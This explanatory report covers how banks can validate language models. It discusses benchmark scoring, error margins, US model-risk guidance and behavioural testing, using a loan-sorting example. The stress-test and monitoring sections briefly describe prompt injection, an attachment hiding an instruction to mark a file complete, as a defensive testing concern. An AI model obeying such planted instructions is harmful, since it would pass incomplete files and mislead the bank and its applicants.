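# Stress tests and benchmark reports as evidence for validating language models

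## Benchmarks, stress tests and validation

Businesses use large language models, which are computer programs that generate text, in customer service, medicine and law. Before they rely on a model, they usually want evidence that it is fit for the job. That evidence is often a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the model's answers. Sometimes it is a stress test, which gives the model deliberately extreme, unusual or hostile inputs to see how it fails. Validation is broader. It is the critical assessment of whether a model performs as expected for its intended use, and of its limits. This definition is close to the one in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Fed and two other US regulators wrote for banks.

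Suppose a bank wants a vendor's model to sort 20,000 loan files a year. The bank's written rules determine which files are ready for a loan officer and which must go back for missing documents. The vendor supplies a benchmark report, which lists the model's benchmark scores and, at best, the conditions under which the vendor obtained them. The bank also runs 1,000 tests of its own on files its staff have already sorted by hand.

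These two pieces of evidence concern different things. The vendor sells a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which many customers build. The bank will use an application that combines that model with the bank's own prompts, data, controls and people. A score for the foundation model is therefore only indirect evidence about the application, which is what the bank wants to assess.

### How a language model answers

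Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training on very large collections of text sets the model's internal numbers so that, given any text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. The software adds that token to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

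Two different answers to the same prompt are not a sign of a fault. Suppose the next word at some point in a loan file has a 70% chance of being "complete", a 25% chance of being "incomplete" and a 5% chance of being "unclear". Ten identical requests would then produce "complete" about seven times. One early difference can also change everything after it, because each later token depends on the text so far.

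A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1, the software uses the probabilities as they stand. At 0.5, it squares them and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which turns 70%, 25% and 5% into roughly 88%, 11% and 0.5%. At 0, it always takes the most likely token. Even then, answers from a commercial service can vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering article from the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this to the number of requests a server is handling, which changes the order in which the server adds rounded numbers and so changes the result slightly.

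For the bank, this means that one correct answer on a file shows only that the model can get that file right. The bank can learn how often it does so only by running the same file repeatedly.

### How a benchmark is built and scored

Benchmark developers choose an ability to measure, collect or write items that require it, and set a rule for scoring the answers. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 283 benchmarks, which differ greatly. HellaSwag has 10,004 multiple-choice items about everyday situations, with wrong options that people reject easily but that tend to mislead models. MT-Bench has 80 multi-turn conversations, and another language model grades the replies.

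Grading is simple when there is an answer key, as with multiple-choice questions. Open-ended answers need a rubric, which lists what earns each grade, and a person or a program to apply it. A language model used as a grader can make mistakes, so *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking its grades against human grades on a representative sample. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

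The score also depends on the test setup, which is everything around the model: the prompt, tools, sampling settings, number of attempts and scoring code. The number of attempts alone can change the score substantially. If a model gets each item right half the time, it scores 50% when the evaluator averages over attempts. If the evaluator instead allows five attempts and counts an item as solved when any of them succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Both scores are valid, but only the 50% is relevant to a bank that will run each file once.

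An evaluator who tries many prompt wordings and reports only the best result has fitted the prompt to the test. The international guidance describes this as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in such work. As a starting point, it recommends keeping 20–30% of the items untouched until the prompt and settings are final, and reporting the score on those items.

### What a good benchmark report contains

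A reader of the vendor's report needs to know which model the vendor tested, how, on how many items, with what score and with what uncertainty. Several groups have published checklists of such details. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a reporting standard for software engineering research, includes the model's exact version and provider, the prompts, the number of executions, the benchmark version, and the date and time of the run. The date matters because a vendor can change the model without changing the product name. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for developers' reports on their own models, adds a statement on whether the developer checked for contamination, which is the presence of benchmark items in the training data and may raise a model's score above what it would get on new questions.

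A usable entry for the bank might list the model version, the prompt, a temperature of 0, one attempt per item, and a score of 90% correct on 500 items, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points.

Few published results include even the minimum needed to run them again. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 public results and checked each for this information. For ordinary benchmarks they required only two settings, the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. Of some 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one required field. For 180 pairings of model and benchmark that both the developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average. Some of these gaps may reflect poor record-keeping in the leaderboards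 from which the collection partly draws. A missing setting does not make a score false, but it leaves the bank unable to check it. The bank will usually also lack an independent figure to compare with the vendor's, since 98.2% of the pairings in the collection had results from only one party.

### The standard error

A score of 90% on 500 items is an estimate, and another 500 items of the same kind would have given a slightly different one. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives it by treating the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. When every answer is either right or wrong, with a share $p$ right out of $n$ independent items, the formula is

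$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{500}} \approx 0.0134$$

or 1.34 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, here 2.6 points, so it runs from about 87.4% to 92.6%. The 95% describes the method: if evaluators drew many sets of 500 items and computed an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the model's true average over the whole population.

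If the bank sorts 20,000 files a year, accuracy between 87.4% and 92.6% would mean between 1,480 and 2,520 files sorted wrongly. But this estimate is valid only if the bank's files resemble a random draw from the population behind the benchmark. For a general benchmark of reasoning or reading, they clearly do not, and the formula does not detect the mismatch.

Adding items narrows the interval slowly, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of their number. If the bank got the same 90% on its own 1,000 tests, the margin would be 1.9 points, compared with 2.6 for 500 items. Halving the 1.9 points would take four times as many tests, 4,000. Small margins matter when a buyer compares vendors. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such calculations, points out that a two-point gap between two models is often within the noise even on a few thousand items. *Don't Use the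 CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using this simple formula at all for fewer than a few hundred items.

The formula also assumes that items are independent, but many benchmarks ask several questions about the same passage. On DROP, a reading test of this kind, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. Similarly, if the bank's 1,000 files came from a handful of branches, each with its own forms and habits, its estimate would be less precise than one from 1,000 independent files.

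The word "accuracy" is also ambiguous. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. A model that always gave the same answers to 500 items, 450 of them right, would have a benchmark accuracy of exactly 90%, with no sampling error. The estimate of its generalized accuracy would still have the 2.6-point margin of error. A buyer almost always wants to know the generalized accuracy, or really the accuracy on its own files, which is even further removed from the benchmark score.

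### Benchmarking in a bank

Bank staff who read that a vendor has "benchmarked" its model may think of a different activity. The *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the OCC, the regulator of national banks, governed American practice until April 2026. It defines benchmarking as comparing a model's inputs and outputs with estimates from alternative data or models. For example, a bank might compare its own credit-risk estimates with those of an outside firm, though neither set is an answer key.

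The loan-sorting bank could do this too, by running a second model or a plain rule-based program over the same files and looking at where the two disagree. A disagreement is a reason to investigate, since either side may be wrong. Agreement counts in the model's favour, but the 2011 guidance warns against drawing a "false degree of comfort" from it. That warning applies here because two language models that learned from much the same text may well make the same mistake. A vendor's score on a test set is therefore not benchmarking in the banking sense, and comparing two models does not measure how often either is right.

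### Three things called a stress test

The term "stress test" is more confusing, because bankers already use it in two ways. The better-known use is for the capital exercise. In June, the Federal Reserve (2026) published results for 32 large banks in a hypothetical recession in which unemployment peaked at 10%, house prices fell 30% and commercial property prices fell 39%. Projected losses exceeded $708 billion and the banks' combined capital ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points, but all 32 stayed above the required minimum. The exercise tests the banks' finances, and the regulator uses models to project losses from the scenario and each bank's data.

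Model stress testing tests the model itself. The 2011 guidance recommends running a quantitative model over a wide range of inputs, including extreme values, to find where it becomes unstable or inaccurate. An analyst might raise the unemployment rate in a credit model step by step until the forecasts stop making sense. Because the inputs are numbers, "extreme" has a clear meaning, and the analyst can identify the range within which the model remains stable and accurate.

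Text has no scale of difficulty that would let a tester find a safe range of inputs, as a credit analyst can. Someone who stress-tests a language model has to invent difficult inputs, such as a loan file with two contradictory income figures or an attachment with a hidden instruction to mark the file as complete. Practitioners call this work red-teaming when the tester acts as an attacker. It can uncover faults that no ordinary test set would reveal. But because the tester chose the inputs to be difficult, a model that fails on 30% of them may fail far less often in normal use. Passing every test shows only that the model can handle the attacks somebody thought of.

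### Reproducible and exhaustive

A test is reproducible if someone can run it again and get a result that differs from the first by no more than expected given the stated uncertainty. A test is exhaustive if it has tried every relevant case. People easily confuse the two, perhaps because both sound thorough.

The vendor's 500-item benchmark could be perfectly reproducible. Ten laboratories could run it and all get scores near 90%, but they would learn nothing about how the model handles a kind of loan file that the 500 items leave out. They would also all reproduce any error in the answer key.

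A test can also be exhaustive without being repeatable. Suppose the bank's form consisted only of five yes-or-no boxes. A clerk could put all 32 possible forms to the model in an afternoon, but nobody could repeat the test if the clerk kept no note of the prompt or the vendor then withdrew that version of the model. Trying every form once also would not establish how the model behaves on each. A model with an independent 10% chance of error on every form would still get through all 32 without a mistake about one time in thirty.

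Real loan files contain free text, so the bank can't test a model on every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. The bank can instead work on coverage, the share of situations arising in use that a test represents.

### Four views of the evidence

People disagree about how much the bank's 1,000 tests and the vendor's report are worth. Some hold that behavioural testing can validate a language model if the tests are numerous, well chosen and close to the bank's actual task. Others think nobody can validate such a model, and would have the bank control its use instead by limiting what the model may decide and having people check its work. Critics of current benchmarks object that many of them do not measure the ability they are named for, so even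 a high and precise score may have no clear bearing on loan files. A last group treats tests as partial evidence. In their view, tests support a decision only as part of a wider argument that links all the evidence to the claim about the system and states the assumptions behind those links.

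## What bank regulators expect of model validation

In the United States, the OCC issued guidance to banks on model validation in 2000. In 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve expanded it to cover how banks build, use and govern their models. Bankers call the 2011 guidance SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it with SR 26-2, which the OCC sent to its banks as Bulletin 2026-13.

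Both documents deal with model risk, the harm that can follow from basing decisions on a model's output. The 2011 letter gives two main causes. A model may contain errors that make its output inaccurate, or people may misuse a sound model because they misunderstand its limits. At the loan-sorting bank, the model makes an error if it overlooks a missing tax return, and a loan officer misuses it by reading "complete" as "creditworthy". The vendor's score of 90% is some evidence of how often the model will make errors, but it is no evidence about misuse, which depends on how the bank's own staff work.

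SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, so it does not formally apply to the loan-sorting model. The bank still has reason to read it closely, because it is the regulators' current description of validation and the OCC's later advice on generative AI draws on the same principles.

### What changed in 2026

The agencies kept the main parts of validation and changed how widely and how strictly the guidance applies.

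| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates | The same, but only if it is complex; simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them do not count |
| Which banks | All those the Fed supervises, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
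| How often to review a model | At least once a year | Depends on the model's purpose, method and rate of change |
| Who validates | Generally staff who neither built the model nor use it | People with enough independence to be objective; the rigour of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
| Generative AI | No mention | Outside the guidance |

A bank below the $30 billion threshold may still find the guidance relevant if it has many complex models or does business outside ordinary community banking.

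Materiality, which is roughly how much depends on a model, already appeared in the 2011 letter. In 2026 the Federal Reserve and OCC made it the main guide to how much work a bank should do, and they derive it from a model's exposure and purpose. Exposure is the weight that the model's output carries in business decisions, which a bank can sometimes measure by the size of the portfolio affected. As for purpose, models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements or manage its financial risks generally rank higher. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may need to do little more than list it, monitor its performance and watch for changes that would make it material.

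The loan sorter could be material or immaterial. If a loan officer reads every page of each file that the model passes, a mistake usually wastes some time, and the bank might reasonably call the model immaterial. If the bank later told its officers to stop checking for missing documents, it would rely on the same model much more, though the model's benchmark score would be the same. The bank therefore has to judge materiality from its own account of how it uses the model, since the vendor doesn't know this.

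The change in legal force is harder to judge. SR 26-2 has no enforceable standards, and the agencies state that they will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. The law firm Davis Polk notes that regulators may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. SR 11-7, issued in 2011, was also nominally guidance. But according to an opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that it was a rule under the law that lets Congress review agency rules. A bank that skipped an annual review under SR 11-7 had departed from an explicit expectation, whereas an examiner who objected under SR 26-2 would have to show that the omission was part of an unsafe practice or broke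 a law.

### Conceptual soundness

In this part of validation, validators check whether a model's design, assumptions and data are justified. For a conventional credit model, they can do much of this by reading and arguing. If a model predicts default from income, existing debt and past missed payments, for example, they can ask why the developers chose those variables, whether research supports the choice, and whether the data include a recession.

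A language model has no short list of variables to question in this way. Its answers depend on billions of numbers set in training, and the vendor may not disclose the training text. The Federal Reserve and OCC suggest that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for models whose theory is hard to assess. They had conventional models in mind, but the suggestion suits the loan sorter well.

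Interpretability measures show what in the input, or inside the model, produces an output. For a simple one that needs no access to the model's internals, the bank could take 100 complete files, remove the tax return from each, and run both versions. If the model applies the bank's rule, it should call nearly all the altered files incomplete. If it does so for only 60, it has passed 40 files that lack a required document. An overall accuracy score could easily hide that weakness, because files with no tax return may be rare in the test set.

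Bankers use "benchmarking" to mean comparing a model with other models. Vendors often publish a table in which their model outscores its rivals, but this is a much weaker form of comparison because it gives only total scores on items the vendor chose. A validator would want to read the particular loan files on which two models differ.

A good benchmark report gives a validator evidence of the testing done during development, which the agencies list among the things to assess. But it can't cover the bank's own design choices: the wording of the prompt, the software that turns scanned pages into text, and the treatment of files too long for the model to read at once. These choices may cause as many errors as the foundation model does, and the bank can inspect all of them.

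### Outcomes analysis

Here validators compare a model's outputs with what happened in the world. A common method is back-testing, in which a bank takes a period that the developers did not use to build the model and sets its forecasts against the results. Suppose a credit model forecasts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year. The bank would expect about 200 defaults. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be

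$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.98} = 14$$

so a count outside the range from about 172 to 228 would be unusual. If 310 borrowers defaulted, the validator would have good reason to suspect the model. A recession could also be responsible, because it makes many borrowers default together, and the validator would have to look into that before blaming the model.

The loan sorter makes no forecast, but the bank can observe the results of its answers. After the model marks a file complete, a loan officer either finds every document or has to ask for one. The vendor's 500 items include no such outcomes, only an answer key that stands in for them.

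The bank's own 1,000 files come closer because they are real, but their answer key is the decisions staff made. If staff sorted 3% of those files wrongly, a model that never made a mistake would score 97%. A validator could get better evidence by looking up what happened to the files afterwards and correcting the key wherever a loan officer later found a document missing.

Outcomes from live use can also mislead. When the model wrongly sends back a complete file, the bank finds out only if the applicant complains or a clerk checks. The bank's records would understate these errors unless staff regularly reviewed a random sample of returned files.

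The agencies expect a bank to compare results with performance thresholds that it has set for itself. The Federal Reserve letter of 2011 called these "predetermined", which matters because a bank that sets its threshold after seeing the results can always pass. A single accuracy figure is also a poor choice of threshold. Say that 800 of the bank's 1,000 test files are complete and 200 are incomplete, and that two models each get 100 wrong:

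- Model A sends back 100 complete files and catches every incomplete one. A third of the 300 files it returns should have gone forward.
- Model B passes every complete file and also passes 100 incomplete ones. It misses half of the incomplete files, and one in nine of the files it marks complete is missing something.

Models A and B are both 90% accurate, but Model A annoys applicants and wastes their time, while Model B fails at half of the job the bank bought it for. The bank could not tell them apart if a benchmark report gave only their overall accuracy.

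### Ongoing monitoring

A model that nobody has changed can still perform worse when the business around it changes. The Federal Reserve and OCC list changes in products, activities, clients, data and market conditions as reasons to check whether a model still performs as expected. The 2011 letter also told banks to verify any extension of a model beyond its original scope. If the loan-sorting bank started lending to small businesses, whose files contain company accounts instead of payslips, none of its 1,000 tests would cover those files. When a bank buys a language model as a service, the vendor may also change the model itself.

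A benchmark report describes one version of a model at one date, so it cannot serve as monitoring on its own. If it lists the version and settings in full, the bank can use it as a baseline, rerunning the items after an update and looking for a change. A stable result would show that the model still handles the vendor's questions as before, but not whether the bank's applicants had begun to send photographs of documents instead of scans.

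The bank needs fresh files for that. Staff could sort 50 randomly chosen files a week without seeing the model's answers, then compare the two sets of answers. At 90% accuracy, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points for one week's sample and about 4 for four weeks' files combined. The bank would therefore notice a collapse in accuracy almost at once, but it might need many months to confirm a decline of two or three points. Staff would also have to sort 2,600 files a year, or 13% of the total, which is substantial work for a system meant to save labour.

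When monitoring shows a decline, the bank can adjust or redevelop the model, or add an overlay, the agencies' term for a correction that people apply to the model's output. Here an overlay might be a rule that all small-business files go to a clerk, whatever the model's answer.

### Effective challenge

The regulators also care about who does the validation. They expect effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the expertise to find a model's faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank to get the faults fixed. The 2011 letter described this as a combination of competence, incentives and influence. It said that developers and users may be the best people to do some of the validation, but only if an independent party critically reviews their work and does further checks.

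The vendor's staff know more about their model than anyone at the bank, but they have an interest in the sale and choose which results to publish. An outside laboratory that repeated the benchmark would be more independent, but it would know nothing about the bank's files and have no say in whether the bank uses the model.

Effective challenge requires someone inside the bank who can delay the project. For example, a reviewer might discover that the branch managers who supplied the 1,000 test files had picked tidy ones. The challenge would be effective if the reviewer asked for a random sample and management delayed the launch until the results came in. If management filed the reviewer's memo and launched anyway, the criticism would not count as effective challenge. A test report can't show which would happen, because that depends on how much authority the bank gives its reviewers.

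### Models bought from vendors

Regulators have expected banks to validate the models they buy since at least 2011, when the Federal Reserve wrote that validation "applies equally" to models developed in-house and models bought from others. Banks sometimes treat a purchased model as the vendor's responsibility nonetheless. In 2026 the agencies acknowledged that a vendor may withhold code, data and methods as proprietary, but said the principles still apply. A bank should seek to understand the model's design, development data and performance, and should monitor the model and analyse its outcomes once it is in use. Someone outside the bank may carry out the validation.

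Regulators also ask banks to document, justify and evaluate any changes to a vendor's model that fit it to their own needs. When a bank builds an application on a foundation model, nearly all of its work is this kind of customisation. The prompt that lists the documents a mortgage file needs is a customisation, and so is each later edit to it. Under a strict reading, the bank would have to rerun some of its 1,000 tests whenever someone rewords the prompt.

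When a bank buys a closed model, its validators cannot see how the developers built it, so its conceptual soundness is hard to judge. They can still do outcomes analysis almost as well, because that requires only the model's answers and the bank's own records. The bank will therefore depend more on outcomes analysis and monitoring than a bank that builds its own model.

The rules on vendors may soon change again, because the agencies have proposed new guidance on third-party risk. In November they gave the public more time to comment (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

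### When validation is incomplete

Regulators have never asked for exhaustive proof, even for simple models, so a bank's inability to test a language model on every possible file does not by itself rule out validating it. The Federal Reserve letter of 2011 describes all models as "imperfect representations of reality" with some degree of uncertainty and inaccuracy. Regulators expect a bank to understand that uncertainty and allow for it, for instance by adjusting the output in a cautious direction, giving it less weight, or using the model only alongside other methods.

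The letter also covers cases in which a bank cannot use one of the key validation tools, for example because it lacks data or observable prices. If a bond almost never trades, a bank has no market price against which to check its pricing model, so it can do little outcomes analysis. The letter does not forbid such a model, but it calls for the bank to pay closer attention to the model's limitations when deciding whether to use it, and to disclose them fully to senior managers who rely on it. Management should then take steps such as adjusting the output, restricting the model's use or relying on other models.

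SR 26-2 also covers the case where a bank uses a model before it has finished validating it. Validation generally comes before first use, but the agencies accept that this may not be possible, for example when a business need is urgent. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell those affected about them, and decide on controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring. The agencies add that "material model risk can remain" even after rigorous validation, so users should keep monitoring the model's performance and supplement its output with other information.

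The loan-sorting bank could follow this approach. It has no outcomes from live use before launch, but it could run the model for three months while clerks continue to sort every file, and act only on the clerks' decisions. At about 5,000 files a quarter, this would give the bank five times as many results as its original tests did, on files that nobody had selected.

This reasoning works best when a bank knows its model's limitations. A validator can write down that a credit model was built on data that include no recession, and management can set aside extra capital for one. With a language model, the worst limitation may be one that nobody has found, such as skipping a page when a form has a certain layout. Telling senior management about limitations does little to protect the bank from an unknown one, though general restrictions on what the model may do would still help.

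### The exclusion of generative AI

In a footnote to SR 26-2, the agencies describe generative and agentic AI models as "novel and rapidly evolving" and exclude both from the guidance. Agentic models are those that can take actions, such as sending an email or moving money. The guidance still covers other AI models. The agencies add in the same footnote that banks' own risk management and governance practices should guide the choice of controls for any tool the guidance does not cover.

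This produces an odd result for the loan-sorting bank. A conventional statistical classifier that estimates the probability that a file is complete would probably count as a model under SR 26-2. A language model doing the same job, with the same consequences for applicants, would not. The 2011 definition already fit the language model poorly, because it required quantitative output and the language model outputs a word, such as "complete". But the 2011 letter also said that more qualitative methods outside the definition should go through "a rigorous control process", so the bank would have had work to do under that letter too.

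The *American Banker* piece argues that regulators were right to remove SR 11-7 for language models, because the framework did not fit them and applying it rigidly had created uncertainty and slowed careful use. But it considers the lack of a replacement dangerous, since examiners would still ask each bank how it tests and monitors generative AI and who provides effective challenge. Examiners were asking banks about AI within two months. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that these questions had become part of routine examinations.

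OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new guidance in April, said the agencies would issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". The request was still being planned in July, according to an article from the consultancy CRA, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

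### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC alone issued the first guidance on generative AI. On November 4, 2026, it published Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*, which contains a framework for examiners who review banks' use of AI. Following an executive order of that autumn, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that federal law had called artificial intelligence, so the term covers even a model that sorts loans. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. The OCC discloses that it prepared the framework with the help of AI and that a person reviewed, edited and approved the text.

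Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure increase. For example, the OCC says that a simple rule-based program that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. By this reasoning, the loan sorter would become riskier if the bank let it email applicants and close their files, however well it scored. A high benchmark score may even add to the risk indirectly, if it leads the bank to let the model make more decisions.

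According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the OCC's view is that some established principles of model risk management may be instructive for AI. Under the framework, a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of validation to the system's possible consequences, how fast it changes, how much its answers to identical inputs vary, and how much it relies on outside or continuously updated models. For the loan sorter, that could mean running each test file several times and retesting after each vendor update instead of holding a fixed annual review.

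The framework covers monitoring of both average performance and "low-frequency events that could cause material harm". If, in one of every 5,000 files, a model with 90% accuracy obeyed an instruction that an applicant had hidden in an attachment, its accuracy would barely change. A bank that tracked only weekly accuracy would almost certainly miss these cases.

The range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is. The OCC treats testing as one part of assurance, alongside documentation, vendor risk and internal audit. The framework also suggests that before deployment a bank may document what a system is for, what it is not for and which data it may access. This document would also help the loan-sorting bank with its tests, since nobody can judge whether 1,000 files cover the intended use until the bank has defined that use.

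The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against its framework and does not intend it to create prescriptive requirements, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The framework therefore sets no pass mark for a vendor's report to meet. In practice, it may still influence banks. *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, a Reuters report by Schroeder (2026), notes that banks typically comply closely with guidance of this kind. Banks will probably use the framework to prepare for their examiners' questions.

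### State and foreign supervisors

The OCC's framework is for national banks and others with a federal charter. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September 2026, the states' umbrella group published its own questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. Whether the loan-sorting bank meets the federal or the state version first depends on its charter, not its model.

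Other countries have been more willing to include AI in their main rules, and CRA describes international approaches as increasingly divergent. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. Its definition of a model allows for qualitative output, so it can cover a system that answers in words. The Monetary Authority of Singapore instead proposed separate guidelines on AI risk in November 2025, covering generative AI and AI agents. Canada's banking regulator published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, which expressly defines models to include AI and machine learning. When the guideline takes effect in May 2027, the regulator will expect a Canadian bank to manage the same loan sorter as a model.

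## The view that behavioural testing can validate a language model

Supporters of behavioural testing accept that a language model is too opaque for validators to justify its design as they would a credit model's. But they hold that a bank can still validate the model for a stated use by systematically observing its behaviour.

They argue that before the bank uses the loan sorter, it needs to know how often the model will pass incomplete files and how often it will send back complete ones. The bank can estimate both rates by running the model on a random sample of its own files and checking the answers. The margin of error is the same whether a clerk, a set of rules or a language model did the sorting.

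Medicine has long relied on similar reasoning. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. Aspirin also shows why validation has to be for a stated use, because decades of treating headaches successfully did not reveal that the drug could seriously harm children recovering from flu.

A stated use also makes testing manageable. The loan sorter receives one kind of input and gives one of a few answers, so the bank can list the loan products, branches and document types its tests should cover. Nobody could draw up such a list for a general chatbot.

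Supporters think behavioural testing works even though a language model's answers vary, because how often it gives each answer stays stable as long as the model and the test setup don't change. If the model labels a file with no tax return "complete" in 70 out of 100 runs, the bank has found a fault and measured how often it occurs.

### Support among bankers

One prominent supporter is Krishan Kumar Sharma, a model risk leader and senior vice-president at Citi. Three weeks before US regulators withdrew SR 11-7, Sharma proposed in *A global governance framework for generative artificial intelligence in financial risk management* (2026) that banks formally classify generative AI systems, and the applications they build on them, as models and validate each one before deployment. In *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* (2026), a comment piece in the trade publication Risk.net, Sharma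 grants that foundation models are hard to validate "in the traditional sense". Sharma wants to bring their particular risks, above all opacity and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), into the process banks already use for other models.

Sharma says the recommendation to classify and validate is based on "real-time testing", but withholds the results "for reasons of confidentiality", so outsiders cannot assess them.

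Sharma published a separate pilot on 100 excerpts from public financial risk documents. It used a fixed June 2023 version of GPT-4 so that the vendor's updates could not affect the result. The hallucination rate fell from 14.2% to 3.1% with structured governance. If governance made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 1,000 such pilots (p < 0.001). Neither rate is a whole number of excerpts out of 100, so the rates must be based on smaller units, such as single statements, or averaged over several runs.

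The pilot is good evidence that a bank can measure hallucinations and reduce them. It is weaker evidence about validation, because it compared governance as a whole with no governance. The model was also nearly three years old when the paper appeared, so the two rates are poor estimates for current systems.

Few banks go as far as Sharma recommends. Xiao (2026), in *The do-it-all machine*, a Risk.net feature, reported that of 13 banks, only Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated language models by default. The others, including JP Morgan and Sharma's employer, Citi, decided according to the level of risk. Most banks had skipped validation for Microsoft's Copilot assistant by classifying it as a productivity tool, according to *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, but Bank of America and Goldman Sachs validated even assistants of that kind.

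Goldman Sachs' job advertisement *Risk, AI Model Validation, Vice President* describes someone who independently validates the accuracy and reliability of the firm's AI models, tests their outputs and builds benchmark models for comparison. Neither the advertisement nor the press reports include any results, so outsiders cannot tell how often validation has led either bank to change or reject a system.

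Copilot is a difficult case for this view because employees can ask it for almost anything, so a bank must first decide which uses to validate it for. Under Sharma's framework, the bank can do this by requiring staff to keep to a library of approved and validated prompts.

Sharma also expected regulators to write separate guidance for generative AI. The OCC's framework for examiners, which followed in November, meets only a small part of that expectation because it does not require validation.

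### Automated tests calibrated to human judgement

Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set out an early and detailed version of the approach for banks in *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models*. The five authors worked at Wells Fargo, the software company H2O.ai and the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. They addressed retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a fixed collection of documents for passages relevant to a question, and the model then writes an answer from them.

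Suppose the bank that sorts loans also has a system that answers loan officers' questions from its lending manual. The manual limits what the system should say, so testers have a definite body of material to work through.

Testing begins with the manual. Software turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings, and uses the embeddings to group the passages by topic. The testers draw passages from every topic, and a language model writes questions about them, from simple look-ups to questions that require several passages. If loans to trusts take up 1% of the manual, a simple random sample of 500 passages would include about five on trusts. The testers could take 50 instead by sampling each topic separately, but they would then have to give those 50 less weight when calculating overall accuracy.

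The topics come from the documents rather than from the people who use them, so a test set can cover the whole manual and still miss what loan officers usually ask. Sudjianto and colleagues partly allow for this by including questions on subjects outside the documents, to which a good system should reply that it has no answer. They also add misleading statements, spelling mistakes and colloquial language.

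The testers then score the answers. One measure is groundedness, the degree to which the documents support an answer. For each sentence of the answer, software finds the most similar sentence in the retrieved passages and records how similar the two are. The testers can average these figures, or take the lowest to find the least supported sentence. Relying on similarity alone is risky because "two years of tax returns" and "three years of tax returns" look much alike, so the method also offers a program that estimates whether the passage logically implies the answer.

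The paper favours such measures over a language model acting as judge, because a judge may have learned the same errors as the model it grades, and because a bank would find it hard to defend one unexplainable model by citing another. The second reason is weaker than it looks because, although the formula for similarity is simple, the embeddings come from neural networks that are themselves hard to explain.

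A similarity score of 0.82 means little to a loan officer, so the method uses scores to predict human judgement. People label a sample of answers as acceptable or not. A statistical model fitted to those labels then converts any score into the probability that a person would accept the answer.

A second stage, called conformal prediction, uses another labelled sample to decide when that probability is clear enough to act on. For each answer in the sample, the testers note the probability that the first stage gave to the label the person did not choose. Suppose this was 0.6 or less for 90% of the answers. For a new answer, the software keeps every label with a probability of at least 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the answer has a 95% chance of acceptance, the software keeps only "acceptable". If it has a 50% chance, the software keeps both labels, so the answer goes to a person.

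For new answers of the same kind, the labels kept will include the human verdict about 90% of the time. That is an average over all answers, and it can hide a higher error rate among the clear cases, where only one label is kept. If half of the answers keep both labels, those always include the human verdict, so the other half could be wrong 20% of the time and the average would still be 90%. A bank that wants to leave the clear cases to the software should measure the error rate on those cases separately.

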